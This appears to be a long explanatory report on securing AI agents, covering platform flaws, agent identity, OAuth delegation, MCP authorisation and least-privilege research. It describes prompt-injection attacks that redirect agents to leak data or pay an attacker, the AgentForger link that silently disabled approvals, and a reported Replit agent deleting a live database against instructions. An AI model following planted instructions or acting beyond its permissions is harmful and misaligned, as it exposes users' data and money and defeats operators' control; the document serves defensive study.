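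Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and completed the fix in June. Neither company knows of an attack that used the flaw, but this is less reassuring than usual because of the gap in the logs. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google Cloud spokesperson says that "No customer action is required," but according to Varonis, both companies recommend checking past Playbook updates for suspicious ones. That check seems worthwhile because the logs show that somebody updated a Playbook, though not exactly what changed.

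A customer who asked who could edit a chatbot would have listed everyone with the update permission on it. If the customer had also asked what the chatbot shared with others, the list should have grown to include the editors of every other chatbot in the project that used Code Blocks. If the invented shop had built both of its agents with Code Blocks in the same project, a temporary worker hired to update the opening hours could have read the support agent's conversations. The shop could not inspect Google's runtime, but it could have asked Google whether agents in a project shared one. If the answer was yes, or unclear, it could have moved the support agent to its own project.

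An agent's access matters even if the agent shares nothing. Unit 42, the research team at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, examined agents on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. Their default identity could list and read every file in the storage buckets of the customer's project. An agent built to answer questions from product manuals could also have read payroll files, if the customer kept both in the same project. Researchers have also found flaws in Amazon's AgentCore platform, discussed below under isolation.

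### Paperclip

Rogue Agent required editing rights, but on Paperclip a stranger could obtain them. Paperclip is an open-source server for running a team of agents. Its developers present it as a platform for "zero-human companies", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes three flaws found by Oasis Security, which sells software for managing the identities of agents and other programs.

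The most serious flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on CVSS, the industry's usual severity scale. By default, anyone could open a Paperclip account without verifying an email address. The new user could then approve their own API credential, which gave them "board-level" access, a high level but below the server administrator's. Paperclip groups agents into companies. Only the administrator could create a company directly, but a user with board-level access could import one from a file, and the file could specify commands for its agents to run. A new user could therefore run any command on the server. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41679* adds that the attack worked against any installation the attacker could reach over the network, if it ran in "authenticated" mode with default settings.

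Another flaw let outsiders read some agent documentation and details of the installation, which would have helped them plan a larger attack. Paperclip's developers had to add an identity check to each part of the API separately, and they had missed several.

The last of the three flaws affected developers who ran Paperclip on their own computers. In that mode, the software treated every request from the same machine as coming from an administrator. But the developer's web browser is also on that machine, and it runs code from any page the developer opens. A malicious page could use the browser to send requests to Paperclip, import an agent and run commands on the developer's computer.

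CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41208* covers a separate flaw in Paperclip that let agents update their own configuration, including a command that the server later ran. Someone with one agent's API key could therefore run commands on the machine that hosted all the agents. Version 2026.416.0 fixes this flaw and the three from Oasis.

A reviewer who asked who could reach the platform without logging in would have found the open sign-up. Working out who could edit the agents would have been harder. The reviewer might have tried the ordinary way of creating a company, found a strict check, and stopped there, without learning that importing a company had the same result with a weaker check. It is safer to begin by listing every way to create an agent that can run commands, and then who may use each one. Layani recommends reviewing and testing an agent's configuration as if it were code. This is clearly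 right for Paperclip, where the configuration file determined what the server would run.

### A link that could build an agent

ChatGPT's Workspace Agents can act in services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and they can run on a schedule. An employee makes one by describing it to a builder, which is itself a kind of agent. Normally, the employee reviews the configuration, chooses which actions need approval and decides whether to publish. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents, found that a link to the builder could contain instructions, which the builder carried out as soon as the page loaded. It named the flaw AgentForger.

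This is a version of an old web flaw called cross-site request forgery. An attacker's link or page makes the victim's browser send a request the victim never intended, and the website accepts it because the victim is logged in. Websites usually prevent this by checking that the request came from their own pages. OpenAI's builder had no such check for these instructions, which could also change security settings.

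In the demonstration, the builder attached apps that the victim had already connected to ChatGPT, so no new consent screen appeared. It set Outlook to never ask for approval, overriding the default of always asking before actions such as sending mail. It then published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. Even the preview acted on the real accounts, though users might take it for a test. Once the agent was live, the researchers could email it instructions, and it would email back the results.

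The attack worked only if the victim clicked the link while logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had at least one app connected. Many employees who use the product would have met the last two conditions, so the attacker mainly needed a convincing email.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8. According to Zenity's press release *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (July 23, 2026), OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. This closes the route the researchers used. But if the builder can still follow written instructions to turn off approvals, anyone who finds another way to give it text could turn them off too. Approval settings would be safer if the builder couldn't change them.

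Anyone who could get an employee with access to the builder to click a link could edit the company's agents. A company listing who could edit its agents would probably have named only the employees with access. Asking who could supply text to the builder would have brought it closer to the full answer, but customers had no obvious way to know that a link could do this. OpenAI's developers were in a much better position to ask that question.

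### What criminals have done

Researchers demonstrated the attacks described so far. Google and Varonis know of no criminal use of Rogue Agent, and neither Layani nor Zenity Labs reports any criminal use of the flaws in Paperclip and OpenAI's builder. But criminals can move quickly once a flaw is public. According to Infosecurity Magazine, attackers exploited one in Langflow, the tool for building AI applications, within 20 hours.

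The largest theft known to have involved a victim's own AI tool took place at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on October 29, 2026. The thieves took about $6.3 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

- In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) says that the attackers had hidden malicious software in an advertisement. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
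- In September, a false recruiter contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer received a coding test that contained malware.
- On October 20, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes, they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then took bitcoin and other currencies.

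The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, attributed the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop and didn't mention an AI tool. Constantin's summary doesn't explain what the tool was or how the attackers used it. The tool may have been an agent that could act on other engineers' machines, or it may only have told the attackers where to look. The theft is still good evidence that attackers will use a company's internal AI.

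In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal argues that the victim's AI was the new element, since the attackers did not need any of their own. He lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he says. Segal runs Cybore, which makes a system for spotting suspicious activity on Zoom calls, so he has a commercial reason to stress fake interviews but less of one to stress Binance's AI tool.

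Segal also calls this the first large incident on public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Whether it was the first depends on which incidents count, since thieves used tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot to get into other companies' systems in 2025. His broader point seems right, and it affects how a company should answer the five questions. An internal tool may receive text only from trusted employees, but an attacker with one employee's laptop can give it text too. If the tool can reach colleagues' computers, the attacker may be able to reach them as well.

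The ordinary failures deserve at least as much attention. A narrower deployment permission might have stopped the theft regardless of what the AI tool did. Segal also points out that an engineer who is suspicious of a coding test has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He doesn't claim this happened at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports, which would cost them almost nothing.

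Attackers also use their own agents to gather credentials, according to Google's September 2026 threat report and Microsoft's account of the ARTEX framework. A threat model should therefore assume that someone will find a key left in public code.

### How a threat model fails

Many threat models fail because teams write them at launch and never revisit them. The organisation in the Australian-led guidance's procurement scenario made this mistake, and the invented shop could have made it too. At launch, the shop's support agent shared nothing with other agents because there weren't any. That stopped being true when the shop installed the opening-hours agent on the same server.

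The platform can also change without the customer doing anything. A new import feature, for example, gives people another way to edit an agent. The shop should repeat the questions whenever it adds a tool, a credential, an editor or another agent, and whenever the platform announces a feature that can create or change agents. It should also repeat them on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, to catch changes that nobody announced.

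A threat model can also fail because its author assumes that a permission does only what its name suggests. The permission dialogflow.playbooks.update sounds as if it controls how a chatbot converses, but it let its holder run code that could affect other chatbots. Google fixed at least two other flaws of this kind in the same product. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* describes one from February 2025, in which people allowed to edit an agent's webhooks (its calls to outside services) could gain access to resources across the project. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* describes another, patched on March 15, 2026, in which users with certain roles could potentially take over a project by importing a malicious Playbook.

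A permission can grant more access than its name suggests, even when the platform works as designed. In the invented shop, the support manager's permission to edit the agent's instructions covers more than the agent's wording. It in effect lets the manager read all 200,000 customer records, because the agent can look up any customer and the manager could instruct it to include other people's addresses in its replies.

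The remedy is to test what each permission does. The shop can set up a separate test project with made-up customers and create an account that has only that permission. Someone then logs in to the account and tries things it shouldn't be able to do, such as reading another agent's conversations, changing an approval setting or opening a file elsewhere in the project. The provider's rules may limit such tests, so the shop should read them first.

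If the tester gets through, the permission is too broad, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it is narrow enough. It took specialist researchers to discover that the Playbook permission extended to other chatbots, and a shop testing for an afternoon would probably have missed it. A shop that can't test should assume that anyone who can edit one agent in a project can control all of them.

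## Giving each agent its own identity

Suppose the example shop finds a refund that nobody remembers approving. The payment service's log records the amount, the time and the credential used. If the support agent uses the support manager's login, the refund appears under the manager's name, and the shop can't tell which of them sent the money. The shop also can't cut off the agent's access without locking out the manager.

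Here, an identity is a name that other services can verify. An agent can use a person's login, share a service account, have its own identity, or carry a delegated token that names both the agent and the person it works for.

### Four ways to log an agent in

The quickest way to give an agent access is usually to reuse a person's login, because it already works. *Agentic AI security*, by Cisco Duo, which sells login protection, describes a developer who wants a coding assistant to read proposed changes and comment on them. The developer gives it the personal GitHub token they use for their own work. The assistant can then delete repositories, and its actions appear in the logs under the developer's name. Revoking the token to stop the assistant would also interrupt the developer.

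The same problem arises when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something. An employee could blame the agent for their own action, or be blamed for something the agent did.

A shared service account at least keeps software's identity separate from people's. In another of Cisco Duo's examples, 20 engineers share one identity, "team-devops-bot", which can change the company's cloud systems. When the agent runs a command that destroys some of those systems, the log shows only the bot's name, so nobody can tell which engineer started it. Disabling the account would stop the work of all 20. Such an account also tends to collect permissions, since it must have whatever access its most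 demanding user needs.

If the agent has its own identity, the log names that agent, and an administrator can disable it without affecting anyone else. Its permissions can also be narrower than any employee's. But the agent's identity doesn't show the service who asked for the action. In the invented shop, every lookup in the customer database would come from the same support agent, so that agent would need access to all 200,000 records, which brings back the confused deputy problem.

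A delegated token identifies the customer as well as the agent, so the database can return that customer's record and deny access to all others.

| Choice | What the logs show | What can be cut off separately | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's login | The person | Often nothing, unless the agent has a separate key or grant | The person's |
| A shared service account | The account | Only everyone who uses the account | The account's |
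| The agent's own identity | The agent, but not who asked | That agent | The agent's |
| A delegated token | The user and the agent | The agent, or one user's delegation to it | The user's and the agent's, if the service checks both |

One agent may need to use more than one identity. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent on Google Cloud whose developer chooses the identity separately for each tool server. The agent makes one query on the employee's behalf but uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A separate program sends email after someone approves the message.

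### Agents that run on employees' credentials

The surveys described earlier found that many organisations let agents share credentials. Data from Nudge Security, which sells software for finding and governing the AI tools employees use, suggest how this happens. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the company's November report, which uses records from customers' systems and so doesn't depend on what managers remember or admit. But Nudge's customers may not be typical, and the company benefits if readers worry about agents they can't see.

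Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations used at least two. Some platforms gave each agent its own account, but agents often used the API key or OAuth grant of the employee who built them, or a connection that a whole team shared. Markovic gives no percentage for this practice, so the report is better evidence that it exists on major platforms than of how common it is.

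Nudge also explains why security teams miss these agents. Employees build them inside products such as project trackers and sales databases, so they run on the vendor's servers, where software that monitors company laptops can't detect them. An agent without its own identity also doesn't appear as a new entry in the company's login system. "Your logs show the employee, not the agent," Nudge writes. It adds that an agent may keep its access when its creator changes jobs. A sales manager who moves to another department could leave behind an agent that still reads the sales database under the manager's name.

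When an employee clicks "allow" to let an AI tool read their email, the permission lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In 2025, attackers stole tokens created by this kind of grant from Salesloft's Drift chatbot and used them to access hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

### How a user's token becomes an agent's token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 8693 in 2020, before anyone was selling AI agents like today's.

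Suppose the invented shop now lets customers open tickets from their account page. A ticket about a late parcel would go through these steps:

1. The customer logs in. The shop's login service, which OAuth calls an authorisation server, issues a token that names the customer and allows its holder to read orders, change addresses and edit the profile.
2. The support agent's runtime sends the login service two tokens. The "subject_token" is the customer's, and the "actor_token" proves that the request comes from the support agent. The runtime also states which service it wants to call and which scope it needs.
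3. The login service checks both tokens and its own rules. The customer's token may include a "may_act" field, which names a party that is allowed to act for the customer.
4. The login service issues a new token, which works only at the customer database, only for reading orders and only for five minutes.
5. The runtime sends the new token to the database, which checks it and returns this customer's orders.

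The new token's main fields would look like this. The values are invented, but the field names are standard.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | shop-login | The service that issued the token |
| sub | customer-48213 | The person on whose behalf the agent is acting |
| act | sub: support-agent | The party that is acting |
| aud | customer-database | The only service that should accept the token |
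| scope | orders:read | What the token allows |
| exp | 10:05 | When the token stops working |

This is delegation because of the "act" field. Jones and colleagues contrast it with impersonation, in which the new token names only the user and the service can't tell the agent from the user. If the runtime leaves out the actor_token, the result can only be impersonation, and the logs are no better than if the agent had used a person's login. Even with both tokens, the login service decides whether the new one names both parties. A platform can therefore support token exchange without naming an agent, so a customer should ask to see the contents of an issued token.

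The exchange also doesn't narrow access unless the runtime requests less or the login service grants less. A request that names several services covers every listed scope at every service. If the runtime requests "read" and "write" for the customer database and the ticket system, it is requesting four permissions, even if it needs only to read orders and write replies. Two separate tokens, one to read from the database and one to write to the ticket system, would be safer.

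The database must also use the fields it receives. If it checks the scope but ignores "sub", the token gives access to every customer's orders. Cancelling the customer's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, because the standard creates no lasting link between them. This is one reason to make the new token expire quickly.

Delegation can't pass on a right that the user doesn't have. A customer may read their own orders but can't grant themselves a refund, so no token from the customer should allow one. For refunds, the support agent needs its own identity at the payment service, with limits that the shop sets. Emailed tickets are harder to handle, since they come with no token and a sender's address is easy to fake. The shop could reply with a login link and keep the agent from looking anything up until the customer has logged in through it.

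### Proving an identity without a stored secret

Token exchange works only if the agent can already prove who it is. If the agent uses a password, someone has to store it where the agent can read it. Moving the password to a secure vault doesn't solve this, because the agent then needs another credential to open the vault. Adding more layers still leaves one secret outside them.

Workload identity removes that first secret. A workload is any running program, and the system that started it already has some information about it. When the invented shop's server starts the support agent, an identity service on the server can query the operating system to find out which program is running and under which account. If the result matches an entry that the shop registered earlier, the service gives the agent a short-lived certificate that names it, along with the private key that proves the certificate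 is its own. The service replaces both before the certificate expires. The developer never has to create a password, copy it into a file or remember to change it.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities, which can take the form of certificates or signed tokens. It predates today's agents and works for any program. NIST names it alongside OAuth as a foundation companies can already use for agents.

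An outside company, though, has little reason to trust a certificate from the shop's own server. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a proposal whose co-authors include staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, would have the platform that hosts an agent sign a statement naming it. The agent presents the statement to the other company's authorisation server, which exchanges it for an access token. An administrator there needs to approve the platform only once and doesn't have to set up each agent. The server's own rules still determine what a new agent may do. The proposal covers only agents that act for themselves, though it is meant to work with delegation. Anyone may submit such a draft to the IETF, and this one has no formal standing.

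Workload identity relies on the platform, rather than a stored secret, to identify a program, so it is only as secure as the platform's separation between programs. The Rogue Agent flaw let code from one chatbot replace the program that ran several others. A certificate issued to that program would have kept working for the attacker. If the invented shop ran both of its agents in one process, an identity service might give them the same name.

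### What platforms and standards offer in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic created it and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. The July 28 release was still the latest specification on MCP's official blog in late November.

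Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Tool servers that support it and run over the web should use OAuth 2.1, while servers that run on the user's machine should take credentials from their local environment. When an agent's software calls a protected web server without a token, the server refuses and should state which scopes the call needs. The software then obtains a token, usually after the user approves the request in a browser. The software can request more access when a later action needs it, so the user doesn't have to approve everything at the start.

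Each token should work at only one server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject tokens issued for any other server. It also forbids a server to forward the agent's token to the services behind it, so the server has to obtain a separate one. Without these rules, a dishonest operator of a calendar tool could try a user's token at the user's bank.

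The July release made six changes to authorisation. For example, software must now check which authorisation server sent a response if the response includes that information. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) says that none of the six is fundamentally new and that they mostly clarify how established OAuth practice applies to agents. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* says that agent identity, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. Tigera sells security software, but the rules support this claim, since they cover the user, the software and the server and don't require each agent to have its own name.

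Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that some older servers may not have kept up with even these rules. Cisco Duo cites 2025 research in which 53% of MCP servers relied on long-lived secrets and only 8.5% used OAuth. Those figures are too old to describe servers in late 2026, but they show that an optional rule had achieved little by 2025.

Companies can also use Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026. An employee logs in once through the company's identity provider, which manages staff logins. The provider decides which tool servers the employee may use and issues a signed statement, which the employee's AI application exchanges for each server's token. MCP Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026) notes that the first step uses RFC 8693, so token exchange is already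 in commercial use for agents.

The extension works in Claude and in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. Model Context Protocol lists Asana, Atlassian, Figma and four others as the first tool providers to support it. WorkOS, which sells login software, reported in August that Datadog, Notion and Slack had joined them. Okta was the only identity provider supported at launch. It said in June that the official TypeScript and Java software kits supported the extension and that Python support was still in progress.

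This gives administrators one place to grant access and one record of those decisions, which would help with the forgotten grants that Nudge describes. But access depends on the employee's existing groups and roles, so an agent may still be able to do everything the employee can on a given server.

The large cloud providers go further and let agents have their own identities. Stevens' example uses Google's Agent Identity. In 2025, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID and Amazon introduced AgentCore Identity. Each works best inside its maker's cloud, but the hypothetical shop's three services might come from three different companies.

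Common standards would help with that, but the IETF's work on agents is unfinished. Its OAuth group held meetings on the subject in September and planned more for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, points out that the group can discuss a proposal without accepting it. By December there were enough drafts that Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, wrote a guide to them. Two unrelated proposals are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is now feeding into work at the OpenID Foundation, a separate standards body. A third draft, the AI Identity Management System, belongs to an IETF group that works on identities for software. A company that builds on any of these now will probably have to change its code later.

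NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, it asked companies how they might identify agents and how agents differ from other software in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The listing for the talk, given on November 10, still describes the resulting demonstration project as "planned". The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project will not at first cover outside agents from untrusted sources. Online shops and banks will have to deal with many such agents, and NIST says that companies struggle to tell an agent from a person when the user has shared a password with it.

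A company can give each of its agents an identity without waiting for these standards. Even a plain service account for each agent would make the hypothetical shop's logs much more useful.

### A known sender can still make an unauthorised request

Once agents have identities, they can check who is calling them, but authenticating the sender doesn't authorise the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should decide whether to allow an action each time an agent calls a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start.

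The problem is worse when agents call each other. In 2026, the security company Pillar reported that one agent in the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, could misuse another. Better proof of the calling agent's identity doesn't fix this kind of weakness, because the caller may be the agent it appears to be.

Suppose the invented shop lets its opening-hours agent pass questions to the support agent. A stranger asks the opening-hours agent for another customer's address, and it forwards the request with a valid certificate. The support agent verifies the certificate and looks up the address. Neither the stranger nor the opening-hours agent is allowed to access customer records, but the support agent is, and it has used its access on their behalf.

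The support agent's runtime should have refused any lookup without a token identifying a customer. That check belongs in ordinary code, not in the model's instructions.

Identity is harder to handle in longer chains of agents. Under RFC 8693, a token can list earlier agents inside the "act" field for information, but services may use only the user and the current agent to decide on access. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft from June, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking such a chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposed a consistent way to describe the acting party across different kinds of token, but that version of the draft expired on November 1. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, makes a similar complaint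 about Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents hand work to each other. Agent2Agent moved to the same foundation as MCP in September, but it is still unsettled which party's token should reach the final service.

A delegated token can't show that the user wanted a particular action either. If injected text leads the support agent to request an order, the token is as valid as it would be for a genuine request. The token does limit the damage, because an attacker who logs in and opens a ticket can get the agent to reveal only the attacker's own orders. But text planted elsewhere, such as in a product review the agent reads while handling a customer's ticket, could still expose that one customer's orders.

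## Limiting what an agent may do

In the invented shop, a delegated token lets the support agent read one customer's orders for five minutes. The token doesn't limit how large a refund the agent may issue, which other tools it may use or how much of a record the model sees. Those limits matter even if nobody attacks the shop, because an agent can do damage by mistake.

### Excess access is normal

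Most people and programs have far more access than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two measurements of this. Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permissions found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they had. Koishybayev and colleagues (USENIX Security Symposium, 2022) studied 447,000 GitHub workflows, which automate tasks such as testing new code, and found that 99.8% had more access than they needed.

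Neither study was about AI agents. Microsoft announced its figure alongside new features of its identity product. Some unused permissions are also necessary, since a company may need to restore a backup only once in five years. The GitHub figure probably reflects a default setting more than thousands of separate decisions, because GitHub then gave workflows write access unless their owners restricted it. That is still a warning for agent platforms, because few customers will restrict a default that already works.

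Agents can also end up with excessive permissions. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose user connects it to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can make changes. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. In 2025, security researchers reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could lead such an agent to publish its user's private code. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented this.

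Broad access can also cause damage without an attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. That was the right fix, because it stops an agent without access to the live database from deleting it, even if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions.

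### The five levels

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can apply least privilege to an agent. The table shows possible limits for the invented support agent. A sub-agent is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent.

| Level | What it decides | Limit for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | Order lookup, refund and reply, but no tool for exporting records |
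| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | The refund tool works only on an open ticket, after an order lookup |
| Arguments | Which record, recipient or amount a call may name | The order must belong to the logged-in customer, and the refund can't exceed $50 or the price paid |
| Data | How much of the result reaches the model | Item, price and delivery status, without the phone number or home address |
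| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A translation sub-agent gets the text of the ticket and no tools |

A list of permitted tools is the easiest of these limits to write, but it doesn't restrict how the agent uses those tools. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a task from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and banking tasks for testing agents. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment to match. The agent needs the tool that updates standing orders. An instruction hidden in the notice requires the same tool, but with a different standing order and the attacker's account. A rule based only on tool names must allow both calls or block both.

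The researchers then tested this on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with 10,471 generated calls, some that the task needed or could reasonably include and many that it didn't need. They weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, so an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as reading the wrong file. A list of the right tools for each task still allowed 35.5% of the unneeded calls, by weight, and would have allowed 99 of 609 attacks. A list that also fixed the arguments allowed 0.2% and one attack. The researchers wrote both lists from the benchmark's own answers, which no company would have in advance. Even so, the stricter list blocked about 9% of the calls that a typical task required.

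A tool can omit the argument that identifies whose data to fetch. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes tools for agents that work for hotels sharing one database. In its safest design, no tool has a field for naming a hotel. The server that holds the database login fills in the hotel, so an agent that has read a hostile guest note can't request another hotel's bookings. The invented shop could likewise take the customer number from the login token instead of giving its lookup tool a field for it.

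The shop must also decide where to enforce each limit. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task, but it is easier to bypass than a check at the service, which may be able to identify only the credential used for the request. The $50 limit should therefore be enforced at the payment service, and the rule about open tickets in the tool's code, which can look up the ticket's status. If the agent also runs its own code, that code may have more access through its execution role, the cloud identity available to it (discussed below under isolation).

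Cloud providers now recommend checks of this kind. *Secure agent tool usage*, from Amazon Web Services, advises companies to check every tool call against a written policy before it runs, and to pass along the identities of both the agent and the user. Practice seems to lag behind this advice. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports that 9 of the 35 developers studied controlled both the data their agents could access and the tools they could use. The sample is small, and some of the other developers may have had controls they didn't mention.

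### Fixed roles and permissions for each task

Companies usually give access by role, a fixed set of permissions for a job such as "support assistant". Roles are easy to manage, but Surapani and colleagues consider them too coarse for deciding whether to allow individual calls, since the right permissions depend on the customer, the ticket and how sensitive the data is.

Suppose the invented shop handles 400 tickets a day. One successful prompt injection exposes 200,000 records if the agent has a support role, but only one if its permission is tied to the ticket. Even an attacker who controlled the agent's runtime for a whole day would then reach at most 400 records, or 0.2% of the database, as long as the login service issued tokens only for customers with open tickets.

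Under this limit, the agent will sometimes refuse legitimate requests, such as a question about a gift that the customer's partner ordered from another account. If 3% of tickets need a second record, the agent will wrongly refuse 12 a day. At five minutes each, a colleague will spend an hour on them, which seems worthwhile to protect the other 199,999 customers. If the agent wrongly refused 21% of tickets, the colleague would have 84 to handle, which would take seven hours, and someone would probably restore the old role within a week.

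The 21% comes from an experiment. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that works out an agent's permissions from the description of its task before it starts. The system grants a permission only if three checks agree:

- The role ceiling lists everything that an employee's department may ever use.
- The classifier, a small language model, reads the task and predicts which of 15 permissions it needs.
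- The prohibitions remove risky combinations, such as reading an uploaded file and sending web requests in the same task.

Noyan used 600 invented office tasks from a fictional company with six departments, each labelled with the permissions it needed. Noyan trained the main classifier, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with a simple word-counting method and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from 2025, which was given six examples.

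| Classifier | Tasks denied a permission they needed | Tasks given a permission they didn't need | Average excess risk per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 43% | 33% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% | 1.12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% | 0.63 |

The last column adds up the unneeded permissions, with 3 points for the most dangerous kind and 1 for the least. An agent with all 15 permissions would score 31. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of those points, and the ceiling and classifier together removed 84.4%. This is good evidence that an agent's task is a much better guide to the access it needs than its department is.

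The 84.4% overstates the system's benefit, though, because few companies give every agent every permission, and the measure counts a permission as removed risk even if the task needed it. Noyan also reports that the classifier removed 78.3% of what remained after the role ceiling, which is a fairer comparison but still counts wrongly removed permissions. With the ceiling and the classifier combined, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

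Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for using the system in a real company: it should deny needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks, and at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be necessary, averaged over the 15 types. No version met both conditions. A newer model might do better, but better predictions can't fix permissions that are too broad. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the classifier's remaining excess risk. In the invented shop, even a perfect classifier would grant that permission for almost every ticket, and each grant would open all 200,000 records unless there were also limits on the tool's arguments.

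The prohibitions added nothing as long as the classifier worked. When Noyan removed the classifier, the prohibitions cut the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one half of a forbidden pair. Noyan therefore suggests blocking an agent only when it tries to use both halves, but didn't test this.

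### Checking every call against the task

Other systems keep checking while the agent works. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) aims to correct both agents that have permissions they don't need and agents that fail to use tools they do need. According to Surapani and colleagues, AgenTRIM first reconstructs and verifies what each tool does, instead of trusting its description. At each step, it then shows the agent only the tools that step needs and validates the call. Its developers at Fujitsu tested it on AgentDojo's attack tasks. It mainly addresses the first two levels in the table, tool inventory and invocation.

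PAuth goes further and checks the arguments. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that OAuth scopes can't do this, however narrow they are. A bank can offer a scope for transfers, or even for transfers up to $500, but a user who wants to pay $100 to Bob hasn't agreed to $499 for somebody else. In PAuth, the user's task is itself the permission. Take the task "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account":

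1. Each bank receives the text of the task. A language model at the bank translates it into code, from which ordinary software works out the exact call that the bank should expect.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400, with a signature that shows where the number came from.
3. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 to Citi and attaches the signed balance.
4. Chase divides $400 by four, finds that the request matches and makes the payment. If the agent asks for $101 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

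In tests on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, PAuth blocked all 634 calls that departed from the tasks. When the researchers reworded the tasks to remove ambiguity, all 100 went through without the user's approval. With the original wording, 71 went through and 29 needed approval. Running the model cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay this separately.

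These results are strong, but the researchers built the benchmark and did the rewording themselves. PAuth also requires every service, or a trusted intermediary acting for it, to read the user's task and run a language model. It suits personal assistants better than the hypothetical support agent, because customers can't authorise their own refunds.

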